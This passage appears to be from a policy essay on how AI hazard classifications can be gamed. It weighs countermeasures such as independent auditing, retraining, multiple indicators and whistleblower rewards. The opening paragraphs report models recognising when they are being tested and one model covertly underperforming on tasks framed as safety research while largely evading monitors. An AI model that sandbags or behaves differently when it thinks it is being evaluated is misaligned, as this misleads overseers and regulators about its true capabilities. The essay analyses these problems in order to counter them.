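Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model may learn something similar in training without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. In early 2026 the testing group Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because its outputs so often mentioned that it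 might be in a test that Apollo doubted how much its good behaviour proved. Anthropic's August risk report lists as one of its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly undermines tests of how it tends to behave. When a model does worse than it can without saying so, it also undermines tests of ability, and therefore the tiers based on them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers instructed it to, and that its written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behavior than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

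Astra has also done this without instructions. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% when matched tasks were presented as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's underperformance. Sol showed almost no gap. The results show that the stated purpose of a task can change a model's score by more than a third, but they don't show that Astra's hazard tier is too low, because the tasks weren't hazard-tier tests.

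### Hazard labels as instruments of policy

Governments also have reasons to distort a classification, usually by making it stricter. China banned Japanese seafood in August 2023, citing radioactivity in the treated water that Japan had begun to release from the Fukushima nuclear plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency had judged that the release would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. China resumed imports from most Japanese regions in June 2025, then halted them again in November, days after a dispute began over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. Japanese media reported that Beijing said the water needed more monitoring, but no published measurement seems to explain the timing.

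An AI classification would be easier to game, because a government can keep its tests classified and a rival country can't measure the hazard with an instrument, as it can measure radiation with a Geiger counter. The US letter of June 2026 and China's draft catalogue both mix danger with national advantage, though neither is necessarily a pretext. A published test that foreign laboratories could repeat would at least let other countries see when a classification didn't match the evidence.

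### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them?

Outside testing is the safeguard with the best evidence, provided that the tester doesn't depend on the company. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

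For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely than the other auditors to falsely report a passing reading, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Both groups of factories had outside auditors, so the improvement came from changing who chose, paid and checked them.

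AI testing is only partly independent. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment, which removes one conflict of interest. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It had ten working days to run its own tests, and it let Anthropic review and edit its summary. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that access improved in October, when Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team and kept no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

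Confidentiality still limits outside scrutiny. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, but nobody else can now check METR's reasoning. METR reduces this problem by disclosing what kinds of evidence a company removed. It also helped in its spring reviews, including one of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, by publishing separate assessments of the original and revised versions, so readers can see what changed after criticism (METR, 2026). METR has also assessed four companies in one exercise, which makes it harder for any of them to choose a flattering method.

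Further training is a promising way to counter covert underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers led by the UK's AI Security Institute trained some models to underperform, and a second team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. However, training a model on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement isn't reliable evidence that a model was underperforming deliberately. This matters little for hazard classification, because the category should reflect the highest score testers can reach, whatever the reason for a lower one. The researchers had trained these models to underperform, so the method may work less well on a model that learned to do so in some other way.

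Using several indicators has a mixed record in preventing gaming. The 2022 chip rule applied only to chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia could escape it by lowering one. The 2023 rule covered any chip that met either of two tests, but the H20 met neither. Adding more tests also catches more harmless products. If three independent tests each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, a rule that covers any model flagged by at least one test will catch 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the harmless ones. A regulator could reduce the effect of these false flags by using the extra indicators only to decide which models to examine more closely, as BIS did when it required notice of chips just below its limits.

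Rules that count related products together block the simplest kinds of splitting. The US chip controls add up all the chips on one circuit board. The European Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later training of a model as part of the same model. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, releases it and then trains it with another 5 × 10²⁴ therefore has one model at 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

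The guidelines are less strict when someone other than the original developer changes a model. A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than anyone needs to remove its safeguards. If two companies in turn each added 30%, both would stay below the threshold. The threshold is a sensible way to limit paperwork because it spares thousands of small developers, but it is a poor indicator of whether the hazard has changed. Nobody has yet tested either rule against a developer determined to get round it.

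Employees often know about weak testing before anyone else. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 17% of the frauds they studied at large US companies, while auditors exposed 10%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks, but it mainly protects those whose job is to manage such risks, and it offers no reward. The evidence suggests that a reward would help more than another reporting channel.

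Penalties are the least tested safeguard against gaming in AI. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that must publish a framework. If a regulator caught one violation in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000 per violation, much less than the cost of delaying a release. Volkswagen has paid more than $30 billion over its diesel cars, enough to worry any developer, but the authorities could prove their case with independent measurements and a fixed legal limit. An AI regulator would often have to prove that a company had misjudged whether its model met the company's own threshold.
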